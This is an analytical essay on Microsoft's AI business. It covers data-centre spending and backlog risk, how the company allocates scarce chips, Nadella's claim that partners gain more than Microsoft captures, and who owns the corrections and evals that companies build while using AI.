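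Microsoft can still pay for new capacity with cash from its own business. Hood expects free cash flow to stay positive throughout fiscal 2027, whereas Herrera reported that Meta's had turned negative. AlphaSense says Microsoft had not yet used the debt markets but would consider more financing if the terms were attractive. A company that builds with its own profits has more time to recover from a mistake than one that must repay lenders, though its shareholders still bear the loss.

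### Contracts for future revenue

Microsoft had $677 billion in contracted future revenue from business customers at the end of September, up 73% in a year. It reports this figure, usually called the backlog, as its commercial remaining performance obligation. About 30%, or roughly $200 billion, should become revenue within 12 months. The backlog includes contracts for ordinary cloud services and office software as well as AI.

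OpenAI accounts for a large share of Microsoft's backlog. Microsoft didn't state the share on the July call, but the backlog's growth rates imply a minimum. The total was then $678 billion, up 84% from about $368 billion a year earlier. Excluding OpenAI, it grew 25%. Even if none of the earlier backlog came from OpenAI, the rest would have grown only to about $460 billion, leaving OpenAI with roughly $215 billion, nearly a third of the total. If OpenAI had made up a tenth of the earlier backlog, its share in July would have been 39%.

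Anthropic is another large customer. Herrera reported, citing Anthropic's prospectus, that the company had committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft computing between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it used the capacity. This averages almost $7 billion a year. The commitment protects Microsoft if Anthropic needs less computing than it expected, but not if Anthropic can't pay.

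Frontier model companies brought in just over a tenth of Microsoft's cloud revenue in fiscal 2026, so Microsoft's future revenue is more concentrated than its past revenue. But all of the backlog's growth between March and June came from other customers.

The contracts are also short compared with the life of the assets. In July, the backlog had a weighted average duration of 2.3 years, but a chip may need to generate revenue for six years and a building for 25. Microsoft will therefore have to renew contracts or find new customers several times before it recovers its investment.

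In the October results, current demand was stronger than new commitments. Azure revenue grew by 48%, faster than the 45% Microsoft forecast. But new commercial bookings fell by 12%, and the backlog fell by $1 billion from June despite a large new Azure contract. Microsoft reasonably attributed the fall in bookings mainly to unusually large Azure contracts a year earlier. One quarter's results can't show that demand is weakening or how strong it will be in 2030.

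### Building in more places

*微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reports that Microsoft added 24 data centres between July and September. It had added 31 in the previous quarter, but the number of data centres is a poor measure of capacity, because one site can use many times as much power as another. Futurum Group's *Microsoft Q1 FY 2026* reports that Microsoft designed its Fairwater site in Wisconsin to grow to 2 gigawatts. At 2 kilowatts per accelerator, including cooling, that would power a million accelerators.

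Microsoft is on course to double its total capacity in two years, which is growth of about 41% a year. Azure's revenue is growing faster, and Microsoft expects it to grow 49% to 50% in the December quarter. Part of the difference came from Foundry, which, according to AlphaSense, had more efficient GPUs, a larger allocation of capacity and higher revenue per token. Microsoft can't rely on the last two indefinitely, because it has limited capacity to move from other uses, and token prices may fall when supply catches up with demand.

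The shortage has lasted at least a year. In October 2025, Microsoft's executives expected it to continue until sometime after June 2026 (Foley, 2025, *Microsoft Q1 FY'26 earnings*). In October 2026, Hood was still telling investors that demand exceeded supply. If Microsoft had badly overbuilt, it would have had spare capacity by then.

Some critics think Microsoft has built too little. In the June interview with Stratechery, Thompson brought up reports from early 2025 that the company had paused some data centre projects. He also said it was putting a smaller share of its cash into capital spending than its rivals were. Nadella denied that Microsoft had underinvested. He said it had started early and had decided not to build mainly for "one model company". After that decision, he said, Microsoft needed sites around the world instead of 10 gigawatts in Texas.

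Spreading data centres out makes their capacity easier to reuse. If demand for AI disappoints, a data centre near a large city can run databases and ordinary business software for nearby customers. A large remote site full of GPUs for training models has fewer alternative uses. Microsoft is building both kinds, and about three-quarters of its capital expenditure in the September quarter went on short-lived equipment, mainly processors. CPUs can do many kinds of work, but GPUs are too expensive to use for routine tasks such as storing email.

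### Who gets scarce chips

While demand for computing exceeds supply, Microsoft has to decide which demand to leave unmet. Nadella told Stratechery that he divides computing among Azure customers, Microsoft's own applications and its research. Azure customers bring in revenue immediately, Copilot earns revenue through seats and credits, and research may earn nothing for years.

Thompson reminded Nadella that Azure had narrowly missed investors' expectations in January, when Microsoft said it had given more computing to its applications and research. He asked whether Microsoft's own businesses came first because they had higher margins and kept customers for longer. "Yeah, and also research compute," Nadella replied. He argued that research had produced the MAI models, which Microsoft can now license through Foundry. He also argued that investors who judge the company every quarter miss benefits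 that take ten quarters to appear.

He also said Microsoft was refusing to sell raw GPUs to "a bunch of Neolabs", meaning new AI laboratories that rent chips to develop their own models. He said renting to them would easily increase Azure's revenue in the short term, but Microsoft had to protect capacity for the customers who had trusted it the longest. He had made a similar argument in October 2025, when Millward reported him telling investors that demand for only one kind of computing was "not a long-term business we want to be in", and that he felt better the day after each refusal.

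The letter's promise of discipline about "who we build it for" fits this policy, which has a cost. Suppose a chip can earn $10,000 this year from a new laboratory. It could instead earn $3,000 a year for five years from Copilot customers, but only if Microsoft serves them now. If the shortage ends after a year, renting out the chip will earn only $1,000 a year from then on. Over five years, the chip would then earn $15,000 from the Copilot customers, or $14,000 from the laboratory and later rentals.

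| Profit over five years | Rent to laboratories | Use for Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage lasts one year | $14,000 | $15,000 |
| Shortage lasts two years | $23,000 | $15,000 |

Giving Copilot priority over laboratories pays if the shortage is brief, because Microsoft gives up one year of high rents to keep customers for five. If the shortage continues, it gives up far more. Nadella's reasons for turning laboratories away are therefore strongest if the shortage ends soon, but Microsoft's older chips would then start to earn less. Prices could fall this way even if demand stayed strong, simply because supply had caught up.

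Azure's established customers may have waited too. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*, cited a Business Insider report in which Microsoft executives said the company was so short of computing capacity that it supplied Copilot before Azure customers. Microsoft's cloud sales quotas were rising by 30% at the same time. If the report is right, it is hard to reconcile with Nadella's statement in June that Microsoft especially didn't want to disappoint its enterprise customers on Azure.

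It also complicates the claim that demand exceeds supply, because part of Azure's shortage would come from Microsoft's decision to serve itself first. Demand from outside customers is easier to trust because they have to pay the market price for a GPU, whereas Microsoft's own product teams can use one without necessarily earning that much from it.

By the September quarter, Microsoft was giving more capacity to Foundry customers, and Azure beat its forecast. That suggests the company adjusts its priorities to conditions, so a customer can't assume that this quarter's allocation will continue. A firm that buys from Microsoft and competes with Copilot has the most reason to worry.

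### The case that Microsoft is building too much

Sceptics accept that the chips are busy now, but they worry that many of the largest buyers of computing are AI companies whose revenue doesn't yet cover their commitments. Fareed Zakaria, interviewing Nadella on CNN in July, said OpenAI had promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars while earning a fraction of that.

If OpenAI couldn't pay, Microsoft would lose a customer that accounts for roughly a third or more of its backlog. It would have to find new users for the equipment, quite possibly while other labs were cutting back and rental prices were falling. Microsoft would also lose as an investor, probably at the same time, because it owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. In the June quarter it recorded a $3.2 billion gain on Anthropic.

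Even without a default, Microsoft could lose some of this business. Nadella told Stratechery that OpenAI and Anthropic would build their own capacity over time, though he expected them to keep using cloud providers. He gave this as a reason not to depend on the two companies, but Microsoft has already signed the contracts.

Microsoft can't stop its rivals from overbuilding, however carefully it plans. Herrera reported that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta expected more than $700 billion in capital expenditure in 2026, of which Microsoft accounts for about a quarter. If together they build too much, the price they can all charge for computing will fall.

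Mark Moerdler, an analyst at Bernstein Research, asked in July how Microsoft would protect itself from overcapacity. Hood gave three main answers. Processors make up most of the spending and have short lead times, so Microsoft can stop ordering them. It can delay construction, or leave a building empty until customers need it. And its customers come from many countries and industries, while its own applications also use the same equipment.

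Being able to stop buying chips is useful, but it doesn't help with those Microsoft already owns. At the September quarter's rate, Microsoft buys about $136 billion of short-lived equipment a year. If it depreciates this equipment over six years and a third of it becomes idle, the wasted depreciation is about $7.5 billion a year, or 5% of fiscal 2026 operating income. If it depreciates the equipment over three years instead, the annual waste is 10% of that income. Microsoft could afford either loss, but its returns would be much lower than Nadella suggests in the letter.

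A varied mix of customers helps Microsoft most when only some of them cut back. A bank and a hospital won't usually cut back on databases at the same time, but they might both decide that AI agents aren't worth the money, and then Copilot would need less computing too. Microsoft's best protection against a general fall in AI demand is its older cloud business, which also needs servers and buildings but uses fewer GPUs.

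Nadella takes the risk seriously. He told analysts that everyone was reading about 1873, when the collapse of an American railway boom set off a financial panic. His answer was to get the products, the mix of customers and the efficiency right, and to expect ups and downs along the way. But the comparison isn't very comforting for someone who owns GPUs, because the chips would soon be out of date, whereas railway tracks were still useful decades after the first investors had lost their money. Data centre buildings and power connections might stay useful that long too.

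On CNN, Nadella didn't rule out a bubble either. He said AI had to produce broad economic growth, or "we're not going to have this movie end well". This is a much harder condition than the ones in the letter, because a company can have full data centres and satisfied customers for several years before anyone knows whether AI has raised growth across the economy.

### The buyouts

On 26 October, two days before the results, Scripps News' *Microsoft offers a quarter of its global workforce voluntary buyouts* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that Microsoft had offered voluntary buyouts (payments for agreeing to leave) to 60,000 employees, about 27% of its staff. Far fewer will probably accept.

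Even if many of the 60,000 left, the savings would pay for little of the building programme. If a tenth left and each had cost Microsoft $250,000 a year, it would save $1.5 billion annually, less than 1% of its 2026 capital expenditure. If all of them left, it would save $15 billion, or about 9%. Microsoft also has to make the payments before it sees any savings.

The buyouts still help Microsoft protect its profit. Its headcount had already fallen by 2% in the year to June, while Hood attributed the growth in operating expenses partly to research computing. Depreciation will rise as new equipment enters service, so holding down payroll helps Microsoft keep its promise that the operating margin will fall by less than a percentage point this fiscal year.

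This shows that Microsoft is looking for savings elsewhere while it builds data centres. It isn't evidence that AI has made the departing employees unnecessary, or that the data centres will earn a good return. The voluntary offer could also hurt the efficiency on which Nadella bases his confidence, because Microsoft has limited control over who accepts it, and the engineers who get more work out of the same chips should have little trouble finding another job.

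## Whether partners gain more than Microsoft keeps

Microsoft's data centres will pay for themselves only if other businesses keep finding profitable ways to use them. Nadella writes in the letter, as quoted by the Times of Oman, that the value these businesses create "on top of and through the ecosystem" exceeds what "is captured inside". Microsoft made similar claims about Windows. Such a claim becomes harder to accept when someone tries to measure it.

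### What the claim compares

Partners seem to count whether they build on top of the ecosystem, like a software firm that sells a claims agent running on Azure, or only make money through it, like a reseller that earns a commission on Copilot licences.

"Inside" is less clear, but it probably means inside Microsoft. In a June essay, Nadella used nearly the same words to describe platforms that "enable more value on top than is captured inside" (Battelle, 2026, *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?*). If "inside" meant the whole ecosystem, a partner's profit would count as value captured inside instead of value on top.

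Nadella also compares two different things, the value others build and the value Microsoft captures. Suppose a partner's software saves a hospital $1 million a year and costs $100,000. The partner has built $1 million of value but captured at most a tenth of it. Nadella's claim is easy to satisfy because it compares everything others build with only what Microsoft keeps. An electricity company could make the same claim, because its customers get far more value from electricity than the company earns from them.

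A partner would care more about a stricter comparison between what partners keep and what Microsoft keeps. The letter doesn't promise that partners will keep more.

### The test attributed to Bill Gates

Stratechery's *The Bill Gates Line* (2018) gave this idea its name in the technology business. Ben Thompson took the idea from a story told by Chamath Palihapitiya, who once ran Facebook's platform for outside developers. Palihapitiya said Gates told Facebook that it didn't have a platform, because a platform exists only when everybody who uses it together gains more economic value than the company that created it is worth.

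The remark is second-hand, and Palihapitiya has told it in more than one way. In Chamath Archive's *A Platform’s Economic Model* (2018), he starts by saying that Facebook should be worth more than its participants, then reverses the comparison mid-sentence. His intended meaning is clear enough because he then says that the businesses in "the Windows world" were together worth more than Microsoft.

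Thompson thinks Windows passed the test, and that Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds do too, because other companies can build lasting businesses on them. He thinks Apple's App Store fails because Apple captures most of the value, through iPhone profits and its control over what developers can charge and how. He considers Google and Facebook even further from passing because they are aggregators, companies that control the relationship between suppliers and users instead of helping the two deal with each other.

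By this distinction, Microsoft may fit both categories. A partner that runs its product on Azure still has its own customers. Copilot, however, sits between an office worker and the model or agent that does the work, and usually selects that model or agent itself. As people start more of their work in Copilot, partners depend more on Microsoft to send work to them.

### The June essay

Nadella made the political case for the ecosystem in "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable". He posted it on X on 14 June, and it drew more than 28 million views, according to IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future*.

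Nadella begins with the fear that a handful of AI models will absorb the expertise of whole industries, leaving most companies without what made them valuable. Profits would then go to whoever owns the models. If that happened, he writes, "the political economy will simply not tolerate it", because there is "no societal permission" for AI that hollows out entire industries. An AI industry that depends on a few models is therefore unstable, however capable the models are. He proposes that every company build AI systems that it controls and that improve with use.

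Nadella repeated the argument a week later in an interview with the Wall Street Journal, according to the Miami Herald's *Microsoft's CEO sends the AI industry a strong warning*. Hess (2026) reported in *Microsoft's Satya Nadella warns against AI profits being absorbed* that Nadella also expected the industry's next phase to rely more on cheaper models.

This is a prediction about politics, and the record is mixed. Google and Facebook took a large share of the advertising money that had supported newspapers. Governments criticized, investigated and fined them, but both companies remain enormous. Voters might react faster to AI if it threatens many industries at once. Or they might not react until the damage is hard to undo, and the arrangement would then last long enough to make its owners very rich.

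The essay also moves too quickly from benefits for companies to benefits for society. Suppose 1,000 insurers each use their own AI to replace half of their claims staff. The insurers keep the savings and no model maker takes over the industry, which is what Nadella wants. The people who lost their jobs would have little reason to be more tolerant than if the savings had gone to OpenAI. Battelle likes the essay but would replace "the firm" with "the individual" throughout.

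When Thompson raised job losses in June, Nadella replied that "if you're not creating opportunity, why would anybody want you to succeed?" (Stratechery). But comparing what partners gain with what Microsoft keeps can't show whether the opportunity reaches any of the partners' employees.

Battelle also objects, on behalf of customers, that if Anthropic and OpenAI serve large companies better than Microsoft does, perhaps that is simply progress. Customers may well accept a concentrated industry in return for a better product, as many do with smartphones. Nadella answers that a company that hands over its expertise loses its most important asset, so it may be worse off later, even with the better product.

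### What the ecosystem consists of

Foundry's catalogue of models is the part Microsoft advertises most. CRN's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience* reported in July that it contained more than 11,000 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft itself. Nadella's 2025 letter gave the same figure. A catalogue this size shows that Microsoft will host almost any model, but most customers need only a few good ones from competing suppliers.

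The number of suppliers that customers actually use is a better sign of choice. Microsoft said the number of customers using models from more than one supplier had grown fivefold since the start of 2026, but it gave no starting figure. Levi Strauss uses models from both OpenAI and Anthropic on Foundry, according to Microsoft. Foundry had more than 40,000 paying customers in July, up over 60% in a year.

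Alongside the models, Microsoft offers tools for building and supervising agents. Agent 365, which lets a company keep track of its agents, had nearly 40 million registered within two months of launch. Microsoft also runs a marketplace where partners sell software to its customers, and it relies on thousands of resellers and consultancies to sell and install its own software.

Partners are often customers too. Infosys, Tata Consultancy Services and Wipro, which install Microsoft's products for other companies, have each bought at least 60,000 Copilot seats. At an assumed $30 per seat per month, they would together pay Microsoft about $65 million a year for 180,000 seats. They would be better off only if they earned more than that from Copilot work for clients or saved more than that by using Copilot themselves.

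Partners may also find Microsoft doing similar work. Microsoft Frontier Company, which tailors AI systems for customers, has 6,000 staff and had completed 330 projects for 164 customers by July. A consultancy may get follow-on business from these projects or lose the customers it most wanted.

### Paying partners to sell more AI

Microsoft's partner programme for fiscal 2027 covers building products, marketing them and selling them jointly with Microsoft's staff. *Microsoft rolls out major updates to AI Cloud Partner Program* (Gliddon and Pollock, 2026) describes new training for sales and technical staff and an AI sales coach called Agent P.

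For resellers, the bigger change is how Microsoft pays them. According to Cloud Factory's *Microsoft FY27 partner incentives*, Microsoft is replacing a flat rebate on resellers' sales with payments for growth, premium products and AI adoption. The Canadian distributor itcloud.ca (2026) also lists cloud consumption among the things Microsoft now rewards. Both companies supply resellers and would benefit if resellers sold more, but their accounts agree.

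Suppose, using invented rates, that a reseller with steady sales of $1 million a year used to get a 4% rebate, or $40,000. If Microsoft instead pays 10% only on sales growth, the reseller has to add $400,000 in sales to earn the same amount. A reseller that keeps its customers satisfied but doesn't increase its sales gets no rebate.

This is a normal way to motivate a sales force, but it conflicts with the rest of the letter. Nadella wants customers to get each outcome for less money, and small businesses often have only their reseller to ask how. But a reseller that moves a customer's agent to a smaller model, or points out that half of the customer's Copilot seats are idle, may reduce its own payment from Microsoft.

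### Who gets what from one sale

Suppose, using invented figures, that a partner sells an insurer an AI claims agent for $100,000 a year through Microsoft's marketplace. The agent runs on Azure and uses another company's model.

1. The insurer pays $100,000, of which Microsoft keeps $3,000 as a marketplace fee.
2. The partner pays Microsoft $40,000 for computing and use of the model.
3. Microsoft passes $20,000 of that to the model maker.
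4. Each business pays its own costs out of what is left.

| | Receives | Pays to the others | Keeps | Own costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | $100,000 | $43,000 | $57,000 | $51,000 | $6,000 |
| Microsoft | $43,000 | $20,000 | $23,000 | $13,000 | $10,000 |
| Model maker | $20,000 | – | $20,000 | $14,000 | $6,000 |

The partner receives more than half of what the insurer pays but makes less profit than Microsoft, because it spends most of its share on staff who adapt the agent to each customer and answer support calls when it fails. The insurer also benefits. If the agent saves it $160,000 a year in work and errors, the insurer gains $60,000 after paying for the agent.

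Nadella's claim is true or false of this sale depending on what we count:

| Measure | Others | Microsoft | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money received (partner only) | $100,000 | $43,000 | 2.3 |
| Money kept before own costs (partner only) | $57,000 | $23,000 | 2.5 |
| Profit (partner only) | $6,000 | $10,000 | 0.6 |
| Profit (partner and model maker) | $12,000 | $10,000 | 1.2 |
| Profit plus the customer's gain | $72,000 | $10,000 | 7.2 |

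Microsoft has commissioned studies from the research firm IDC that estimate how many dollars partners take in for each dollar of Microsoft's revenue. These multipliers use gross revenue, as in the first row, so adding a reseller raises them. If the partner sold the agent to a reseller for $100,000 and the reseller charged the insurer $110,000, the partners' combined revenue would be $210,000 and the ratio would more than double, to 4.9, though the insurer would have paid $10,000 more for the same agent.

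Partners would find it much harder to match Microsoft's profit than its revenue. They would need sales of $331.8 billion to match its fiscal 2026 revenue, but about $1.55 trillion, at a 10% margin, to match its operating income of $155.2 billion. Not all of Microsoft's profit comes from its ecosystem, so the real profit threshold is lower, but it would still require several times the sales needed to match revenue.

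Gates's version of the test, which uses company valuations, has a different flaw. Nadella told Stratechery that OpenAI might go public at a trillion-dollar valuation. OpenAI builds on Azure, so it presumably counts as a participant, as does Anthropic. Together they could supply much of the value Microsoft needs to pass the test. The ecosystem would then meet the letter's standard largely because a few model companies had become immensely valuable, which is the outcome Nadella warned against in June.

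Any of these totals can also include value that would have existed without Microsoft. In the example, the insurer gains $60,000 from the claims agent. If it could have gained $55,000 from a similar agent on Amazon's cloud, Microsoft's ecosystem made it only $5,000 better off. The letter's word "enables" accurately describes only that $5,000.

Microsoft can't calculate the total gain to partners and their customers, since it doesn't know the partners' costs or the customers' savings. But it knows what sellers in its marketplace take in and what they pay for Azure. It could publish the median partner's sales, the share that goes back to Microsoft and how many partners are still selling after three years. These figures would be more useful to someone deciding whether to build on Azure than a claim about the total, which a few very successful partners could make true by themselves.

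### When Copilot copies a partner

A partner's biggest worry may be that Microsoft will add its own version of the partner's product to Copilot. Suppose a software firm charges 1,000 companies $10,000 a year each for a contract-review tool. Microsoft then adds contract review to Copilot at no extra charge, and 600 of those companies, which already have Copilot, cancel the firm's tool.

| Partner, per year | Before | After |
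|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0 million | $4.0 million |
| Payments to Azure | $3.0 million | $1.2 million |
| Other costs | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |
| Profit or loss | $2.0 million | –$2.2 million |

The partner is $4.2 million a year worse off and probably won't survive without large cuts. But the 600 customers save $6 million, so if Copilot's version is just as good, the partner and customers together gain $1.8 million, which makes Nadella's claim more true. If Copilot's version is worth $3,000 a year less to each customer, the customers' gain falls to $4.2 million and only offsets the partner's loss.

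This calculation covers only one year and one partner. Other developers will notice what happened and may decide not to build the next tool, and that loss can't be counted. Microsoft therefore has a reason not to scare developers off, but it may matter less to the manager responsible for this year's Copilot sales.

Nadella told Stratechery that Microsoft would concentrate its own agents on coding, security and knowledge work, while in fields such as science it would mainly help others. Partners therefore face the greatest risk of competition from Microsoft in those first three areas. Knowledge work includes summarising meetings and reviewing contracts, so partners that sell software for these tasks are more exposed than those that make laboratory software.

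Microsoft has already done something like this with Anthropic, whose Cowork agent carries out office tasks on a user's computer. When Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork, it said it had worked closely with Anthropic and "took what they've done". Microsoft moved the idea to the cloud, added controls for companies and put it in its expensive E7 bundle. Anthropic agreed to this and gained a new source of revenue by supplying the models. By June, however, Nadella was saying that the Cowork he used ran mostly on OpenAI's GPT models, although Thompson found that Microsoft's documentation still listed only Anthropic's. If Microsoft can replace the models too, Anthropic could end up without the customer or the model revenue.

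The code editor Cursor supports Microsoft's case, because its developers built value on Microsoft's work that Microsoft did not capture. They started from VS Code, Microsoft's free editor, and turned it into a product that took business from Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. Thompson told Nadella that they "ate your lunch". Nadella gave them "lots of credit" and compared the rivalry to Microsoft's old one with Borland, a maker of programming tools, which Borland lost.

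Bundles make it harder for partners to compete even when their products are better. Nadella defends them by saying that a company with an agent also needs security, monitoring and a safe place to run it, and would otherwise have to look for "five different things". Some partners agree. Zac Paulson of ABM Technology Group, which sells and manages Microsoft products, told CRN that it was "emotionally taxing to have 27 different places" to go for technology. But a partner that makes a single specialist product has to persuade customers to pay for something they already seem to own.

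### Cheap models and the companies that sell around them

The most common criticism of Nadella's argument is that it suits Microsoft. Battelle points out that the plan in the June essay "conveniently" requires companies to rely on suppliers like Microsoft, and that Microsoft had announced its own models for businesses a week or so earlier, using the essay's phrase "hill-climbing machine". Ojha argues in *Satya's Convenient Truth* that if value moves from the model to the software around it, it goes to memory, permissions, company data, monitoring and workflow, which Microsoft "already sells, bundles, secures, bills, and calls a platform".

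The economic idea behind this is complements, which are products that people use together. When one gets cheaper, demand for the other rises. Game consoles and games are the usual example, and BCG's *What is your business ecosystem strategy* uses them to explain why console makers cultivate outside developers. An AI model and the platform that runs it are also complements, because a company needs both to complete a task.

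Suppose customers buy 1,000 tasks a day at $100 each, and 30 more for every dollar the price falls. The model maker charges $70 per task and the platform $30. Competition then pushes the model's price down to $20.

| Model | Platform | Total price | Tasks a day | Platform's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | $30 | $100 | 1,000 | $30,000 |
| $20 | $30 | $50 | 2,500 | $75,000 |
| $20 | $60 | $80 | 1,600 | $96,000 |

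The platform's revenue more than doubles without any change in its price. In the last row, the platform doubles its price and its revenue rises further. Customers still pay $20 less than they did at first, but the platform gets $30 of the $50 the model maker gave up. Microsoft therefore gains when models become cheap and interchangeable, provided that its platform doesn't become cheap and interchangeable too.

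Microsoft already makes money this way from databases. PostgreSQL is free software, and Microsoft charges companies to run it for them. Its revenue from PostgreSQL grew by 55% in the year to June. Nadella made a similar point about AI in a November 2025 podcast. According to Longport, an investor news feed, he said that AI work on Azure needs many supporting services besides the chips, and that a large part of the profit comes from those services.

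He went further on the All-In podcast in September. 林 (2026), in *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型*, reports that he compared closed models to Windows and SQL Server, and open ones to Linux and MySQL, and welcomed the competition between them. He said that if the model makers took all the profit, companies that build applications could not survive. Microsoft makes Windows and SQL Server, and for years it fought hard against free alternatives to them. The company has been more accepting of free software since it started renting out the computers that run it.

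Very cheap models would cost Microsoft some money, because it owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, sells them computing and charges for its own MAI models. But its cloud and office businesses are much larger than its income from models, and both benefit when customers can change models without leaving Microsoft.

### Can an interested argument be right?

Microsoft's motive is a good reason to check Nadella's argument, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. Ojha mocks Nadella's motives but concludes that he is "probably right", because a large company can't base its AI strategy on the hope that one lab will keep its prices reasonable and its best model available. Customers had recently lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 overnight, which illustrates the risk of depending on one lab.

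Nadella gave a less dramatic example of the savings in June, when he described an agent at Land O'Lakes, the American farming cooperative, that got the same outcome from a model with 5 billion parameters as from one with 500 billion. A customer that can switch to a smaller model in this way is better off whether or not Microsoft also profits. Using several models is also sensible because it makes the customer less dependent on any one supplier.

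Nadella told investors in July that "every model is substitutable", but he didn't say that about Azure, Microsoft 365 or the software that connects them. His argument leaves out dependence on a platform, which can be as costly as dependence on a model. A company that has put its documents, permissions, agents and monitoring into Microsoft's products can switch from GPT to Claude in an afternoon and still be unable to leave Microsoft within a year.

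According to 林, Nadella suggests that companies test for lock-in by replacing the underlying model with another. If the system's eval results collapse, the company is locked in. The same test could fairly apply to the platform. A company could move one working agent, with its records and permissions, to another cloud and see what breaks and what the move costs. If the move costs $50,000 and the agent saves $10,000 a year compared with doing the job by hand, Microsoft could raise its price by nearly $10,000 a year before the customer had a reason to move the agent or go back to doing the job by hand.

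Two paragraphs after Ojha's essay, apparently a reader's comment, give the best short argument that the outcome isn't settled. The comment says the platform has the advantage if any company can swap models. But if any platform can use any model, companies can swap platforms too, and the advantage returns to whoever has the best model. On this view, Microsoft and the labs are each betting that the other's product will become a commodity first.

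The writer leaves out the possibility that competition pushes down the price of both models and platforms, which would leave customers with most of the gain. This result would best support Nadella's claim that others gain more than Microsoft captures, but it would probably be the worst one for Microsoft's shareholders.

### What regulators have asked

Nadella warned in June about a few models taking all the value, but there are also only a few large clouds. By the end of 2025, competition authorities in the UK, the EU and the US were examining Microsoft's part in the cloud market.

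The UK's Competition and Markets Authority finished an investigation of cloud services in July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of the market, that few customers switched providers, and that Microsoft weakened competition by charging more for software such as Windows Server when customers ran it on a rival's cloud. It recommended considering whether to bring both companies under a regime that would let it impose specific rules on them. Microsoft replied that the market was dynamic and highly competitive, and that the authority had overlooked how quickly AI was changing it.

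In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Azure and Amazon's cloud should come under the Digital Markets Act, which places extra duties on the largest platforms. The Commission aimed to finish in about a year. Microsoft again described the cloud market as competitive and said it would cooperate. In the US, the press reported in late 2024 that the Federal Trade Commission was broadly investigating Microsoft's cloud, licensing and AI businesses.

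The licensing complaint is directly relevant to the letter because a partner that would rather run its product on Google's cloud may stay on Azure if Microsoft's software costs more on Google's. The partner may then appear in Microsoft's figures as a satisfied member of the ecosystem, even though its presence would reflect Microsoft's pricing as much as the value it gets from Azure.

Regulators can also be too slow to help a company that Microsoft has copied. The workplace messaging firm Slack complained to the Commission in July 2020 that Microsoft was bundling its competing product, Teams, with Office. In September 2025, four years after Salesforce acquired Slack, the Commission accepted Microsoft's binding promises to sell Office without Teams at a lower price and make Office work better with rival products.

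## Who owns what an AI system learns inside a company

Nadella's ecosystem can spread value widely only if the companies in it keep what they learn from using AI. An insurer whose staff correct an AI agent for two years will have a detailed record of how the company judges claims. If the model's maker can learn from that record, it could sell the same judgement to the insurer's rivals. An insurer with sole use of the record can apply what it has learned to whichever model is cheapest.

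### Token capital and the learning loop

Nadella uses the term "token capital" for the AI assets a company owns, including records of past runs, evals, tuned models, and the context and memory that agents use. CRN reported that he said on the July earnings call that he wanted customers to control their own destiny in building both token capital and human capital.

A company builds token capital through what Nadella calls a learning loop. Here is how one might work at the insurer:

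1. An agent reads a claim for water damage and recommends paying $4,000.
2. The insurer's software saves a trace, which includes the documents the agent read, the tools it used and its answer.
3. An adjuster cuts the payment to $2,500 because a slow leak caused some of the damage, and the policy excludes slow leaks. The adjuster notes the reason.
4. The insurer adds the claim and the correct payment to its evals.
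5. It adds a rule about slow leaks to the agent's instructions. Once it has several thousand corrections, it can also use them to tune a model.
6. It tests the new version on claims it kept out of the tuning, and adopts it if it makes fewer mistakes.

Suppose the insurer processes 10,000 claims a month and adjusters correct 10% of them, spending five minutes on each at $30 an hour. The corrections cost $2,500 a month. If the loop halves them, the insurer saves $1,250 a month in adjusters' time, plus whatever the wrong payments would have cost. If the insurer loses its records, it has to pay adjusters to make the same kinds of corrections again.

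Some of these assets are easier to keep than others:

| Asset | In the example | After a change of model |
|---|---|---|
| Traces and corrections | The adjuster's note about the slow leak | Still useful |
| Evals | 500 past claims with the correct payments | Still useful |
| Context | The written rule about slow leaks | Useful, though the wording may need work |
| Memory | The agent's notes on earlier claims | Useful if the new model can read them |
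| Tuned weights | A model trained on 5,000 corrections | The insurer has to tune the new model from scratch |

The corrections are therefore worth more to the insurer in the long run than the model it tunes with them, because it can reuse them to tune the next model.

### Arrow's paradox and Nadella's reversal

Nadella described the danger of losing this knowledge in "The Reverse Information Paradox", an essay he posted on X on 12 July. PPC Land's *Nadella says using AI models forces firms to leak their own know-how* is the longest account of the essay.

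The title refers to a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in a 1962 paper on why markets invest too little in invention. A buyer can't judge what information is worth without seeing it, but a buyer who has seen it has "in effect acquired it without cost". Suppose a consultant offers to tell the insurer, for $50,000, which repair firm inflates its invoices. The insurer won't pay without knowing whether the tip is any good. Once the consultant names the firm, the insurer can stop using it and keep the $50,000. Patents solve part of the problem, because they let inventors reveal an idea and still charge others for using it.

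In Arrow's paradox the seller risks giving information away, but Nadella argues that with AI the buyer does. A model can do a company's work well only if the company tells it how that work is done. Using the model also produces what he calls "exhaust", meaning employees' prompts, the tools their agents use and, above all, the corrections they make. The supplier can learn from this, while the customer finds out very little about what the supplier has learned. Nadella concludes that companies give AI suppliers knowledge as well as money, and that economic value will move to whoever owns the systems that do the learning.

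The reversal is only partly convincing. Arrow's paradox is inherent to information, since nobody can evaluate a tip without learning it, but Nadella's problem depends on what the supplier does with the customer's information afterwards. The Next Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice* summarised his argument as "Every fix teaches the model", but a model's weights don't change when a user corrects it. The developer has to store the correction and train on it later, and a contract can forbid that.

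Companies already tell lawyers and consultants their secrets, knowing that those people may later work for a competitor. The main differences with AI are that one lab can serve thousands of competing firms and that those firms cannot see what the lab trains on.

"Paying twice" is also a little misleading, because a company that reveals its knowledge still has it. Suppose the insurer's method of spotting inflated invoices saves it $1 million a year. If every insurer gets the method through the next model, the first one still avoids the inflated invoices but loses its advantage, and competition will probably pass much of the saving on to policyholders. The harm comes later, if insurers stop looking for better methods because they can't profit from them. This is close to Arrow's original worry about invention, and I think it's the best reason to take Nadella's version seriously.

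Nadella compares a company's know-how to what the economist Friedrich Hayek called knowledge of time, place and circumstance, which Nadella says "no one else can hold". This weakens his case, because knowledge that no one else can hold can't pass to another company. Some of the insurer's knowledge is of this kind, such as which of its branches files paperwork late, but a rule for recognising slow leaks would be useful to any insurer.

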